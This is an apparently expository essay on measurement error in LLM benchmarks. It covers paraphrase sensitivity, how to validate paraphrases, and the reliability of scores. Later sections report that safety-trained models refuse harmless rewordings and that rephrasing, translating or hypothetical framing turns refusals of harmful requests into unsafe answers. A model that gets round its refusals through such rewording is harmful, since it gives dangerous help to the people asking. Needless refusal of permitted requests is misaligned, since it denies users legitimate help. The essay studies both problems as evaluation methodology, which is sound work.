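In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, by paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces, padding or personas. For each model, they split the variance in right-or-wrong answers into variance between items and variance between versions of the same item. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models, and for more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

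These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording. Each version ran only once, so the shares include any run-to-run noise, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. They also include the effects of typos and padding, which hurt performance more than paraphrases did. If all the difficulty in the invented benchmark comes from content, the same calculation would attribute 52% of a model's variance to versions, although wording contributes only 14% and run noise the rest.

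Li and Ni avoided run noise by taking the answer option the model gave the highest probability, so repeating a prompt gave the same result. They tested 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test. Each model answered every question under 32 configurations, which combined four instruction wordings, four orders of the answer options, and zero or two solved examples.

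They then estimated how reliably results from one configuration show which items are hard for a given model. The reliability was at most 0.65 for every model, so at least 35% of the variation in which items a model solved depended on the configuration. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised reliability to at least 0.85 for the 13 models that scored above chance. For the two models near chance, it rose only from 0.04 to about 0.55, because their answers contained little information about the items.

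A steady average can hide this variation. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy varied by just 1.1 points across the 32 configurations, but the reliability of its item difficulties under one configuration was only 0.65. The model failed different items under different configurations, but roughly the same number each time.

The ARC-Easy results support averaging over prompts, but they don't show how much paraphrasing the questions would help, because the configurations left the questions unchanged. The estimate also combines the effects of instructions, option order and solved examples. Rankings in this study were more stable than in the 2024 results. Li and Ni found 93 pairs of models in which one was clearly better both with and without solved examples. When they wrote four new instructions, the order reversed for only one of these pairs.

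### Producing and checking a paraphrase set

The formula assumes that an item's wordings are interchangeable. A language model can draft them, but the evaluator has to check that each draft keeps the original item's meaning, answer and approximate difficulty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also requires the answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method to stay fixed.

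Newer models draft better paraphrases. An annotator accepted 90% of GPT-3.5's paraphrased instructions for LMENTRY and 84% of those for BIG-Bench Hard. For *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, and about 98% of three annotators' quality ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Harmful requests need another method, because safety-trained models often refuse to reword them or distort their meaning. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, paraphrased such requests by machine-translating them into another language and back.

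The most obvious objection to paraphrasing is that it can change an item's meaning, and even a few bad paraphrases can distort scores substantially. Suppose each item has five wordings, four of them paraphrases, and 10% of the paraphrases change the correct answer, so that every model scores zero on them. A model that should score 80% will score 73.6%, and one that should score 60% will score 55.2%. The ranking stays the same, but both scores are too low, and adding more paraphrases with the same error rate makes the bias slightly larger.

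The check should therefore cover the answer as well as the general meaning. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They applied this test to the four word-level changes most likely to fail it, including typos and deleted function words. A language-model judge found five failures in 2,400 cases. In some, the change had damaged a phrase like "greater than" or removed an "of" or "to" that linked two quantities.

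Automatic similarity scores are a weaker test. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless requests. It kept a paraphrase if its embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, had a similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's, and if it also had enough rewording and a moderate risk score from three automatic classifiers. A question asking which option is legal would probably pass such a similarity test as a paraphrase of one asking which is illegal. A language-model filter can be stricter. The filter in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of models that screen text for safety, had a precision above 90% on highly similar sentence pairs. Some errors would still get through, so a person should read at least a sample.

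A paraphrase can change a question's difficulty without changing its answer. In one of their strategies, Anonto and colleagues soften or harden keywords. Changing "kill" to "stop" in a question about computer processes preserves the request but removes the word most likely to trigger a refusal. In *Brittlebench*, models given a HumanEval prompt with wrongly split words copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run.

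The evaluator can look for such shifts by giving all the wordings to a separate group of calibration models. With the invented components and 20 calibration models, the difference in success rate between two wordings of one item has a standard error of about 10 points, so the evaluator can detect only large shifts in single items. Averaging the differences over 100 items reduces the standard error to about 1 point, so the evaluator can tell whether paraphrases are generally easier or harder than the originals.

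When a paraphrase gives an unusual result, the evaluator should reread it and delete it only if the text has a fault. Deleting every paraphrase that gives an unusual result would remove the variation that paraphrasing is supposed to average out. The remaining paraphrases would agree because they had been selected for agreement, and the benchmark would look more reliable than it is.

Every model then has to answer every wording that passes, because using different prompts can create false differences between models. Li and Ni showed this by randomly splitting each model's instruction wordings and option orders into two halves and testing whether the model did better on one half. When they pooled the results with and without solved examples, their test produced a false winner in 18.7% of the splits. Requiring a clear difference in the same direction both with and without solved examples reduced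 this to 3.6%. The last step is to average each model's scores within each item, as in the grouped analysis.

### Paraphrasers that favour some models

A language model has a recognizable style, so its paraphrases may suit some of the tested models better than others. The table gives average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks in *Brittlebench*, with no solved examples in the prompts. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases by changing mainly the vocabulary, mainly the sentence structure, or whatever it chose.

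| Model | Original | Vocabulary | Structure | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 46.2% | 45.3% | 46.7% |

Paraphrasing roughly doubled the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, from 4.7 points to between 9.3 and 10.0. Independent wording effects would mostly cancel over so many items, so GPT-5's drop of about 5 points probably has a systematic cause. The paraphrases' high quality ratings don't rule this out, because annotators judged their meaning, not their effect on each model.

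Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier for some open-weight models by standardizing the language, or that models may do better on text written by a model. Neither explanation fits GPT-5's loss. GPT-5's score fell 3.7 points when the only change was added spaces around punctuation, so GPT-4o's style is unlikely to be the main reason. GPT-5 may have benefited from familiarity with the original text, or the study's minimal reasoning setting may have made it unusually sensitive to changes in the text. The effect of paraphrasing on Llama 3.1-70B also depended on the prompt. The model gained about 2 points when the prompt had no solved examples but lost 3 to 4 points when it included some.

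If a paraphraser's style suits some models better than others, it adds a term to the error variance that increasing $n$ or $k$ does not reduce. Suppose this term is 0.001, so that the style typically moves a model's average by about 3 points. The reliability of 100 items in five wordings then falls from 0.942 to 0.861, slightly below the 0.870 for the original items answered once. Using five unrelated paraphrasers, each for one wording of every item, divides the term by five and raises the reliability to 0.924.

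An evaluator can collect paraphrases from people and from several developers' models, and report scores separately by source. If a model's score drops only on one source's paraphrases, the style of that source is the likely cause. If it drops on all the paraphrases, the original score may have been too high because the model had seen the questions in training. Newly written items can help distinguish memorization from a general sensitivity to phrasing.

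### When sensitivity to wording is the result

Averaging over paraphrases treats differences between wordings as noise, but users may need to know about those differences. Someone building a product can choose the best instruction, whereas members of the public will phrase the same question in many ways. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for these uses. On LMENTRY, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based models when each used its best instructions, but did worse on average over all the instructions.

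Safety evaluations in particular need more than an average over different wordings, because a person who wants harmful help can keep rephrasing the request. Zhou and colleagues gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate of unsafe answers was 14.9% for the originals and between 6.5% and 14.3% for the other forms. The average over all five forms was 10.2%, which makes the model look safer than the originals alone do. But 27.8% of the requests produced an unsafe answer in at least one form.

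Depending on which of the five models was tested, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in their original form and an unsafe one in another. Run-to-run noise does not explain this for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the two models that the researchers tested further. They ran the original requests five times on these models at temperature 0, the setting that makes output least random, and no safe answer became unsafe. Changing the form led to new unsafe answers on 6.2% and 9.2% of the requests.

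The share of requests that fail in at least one form can only rise as an evaluator adds forms, so it is meaningful only alongside the number and kinds of forms used. It should not replace the average when the claim concerns ordinary use. Changing the form can also turn answers into refusals. On 250 harmless requests from XSTest, it led models to refuse between 6% and 18% of the requests that they had answered in the original wording. Anonto and colleagues likewise treat it as a fault to measure when a model refuses one harmless wording and accepts another.

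A report can give both the average score across each item's paraphrases, for comparing models, and the share of items whose outcome changes with the wording. Measuring that share requires repeated runs of one wording, since some outcomes would change even if the wording stayed the same. The evaluator should also check whether the sensitivity comes from the model or from the test software. With one of Li and Ni's instructions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 36.6% when two solved examples appeared in the same message as the question, and 89.5% when they appeared as earlier turns of a conversation.

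Scores should be kept separate for conditions that readers would name in a claim, such as the number of solved examples. Without solved examples, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points on ARC-Easy, but with two examples it led by 16.6. Averaging the two results puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Hung's preference instruments raise a similar problem, because a forced choice and an exchange rate are different questions, not two wordings of the same question.

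A rough calculation from one comparison in the study of harmful requests suggests that averaging a safety score over several forms of each request reduces its error less than adding distinct requests does. GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe answers to 28 of the 370 original requests and 50 of the Chinese translations, with 26 requests unsafe in both, so the outcomes in the two forms have a correlation of 0.66. If the two forms had equal unsafe rates, averaging them would reduce the standard error from the choice of requests by about 9%. Unlimited forms with the same correlation would reduce it by about 19%, and another 370 distinct requests would reduce it by 29%.

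In the actual data, averaging the two forms raises the standard error from 1.38 to 1.44 points, because the translations have a higher unsafe rate and rates closer to 50% have more variance. Other wordings could give a different result, since this was the only comparison with a statistically significant increase in unsafe answers and a translation is a larger change than an ordinary paraphrase. Messing projects that using three judges and three judge prompts instead of one of each would lower the standard error for 141 safety items by 49%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5% of the error variance, so most of that reduction probably comes from the extra judges.
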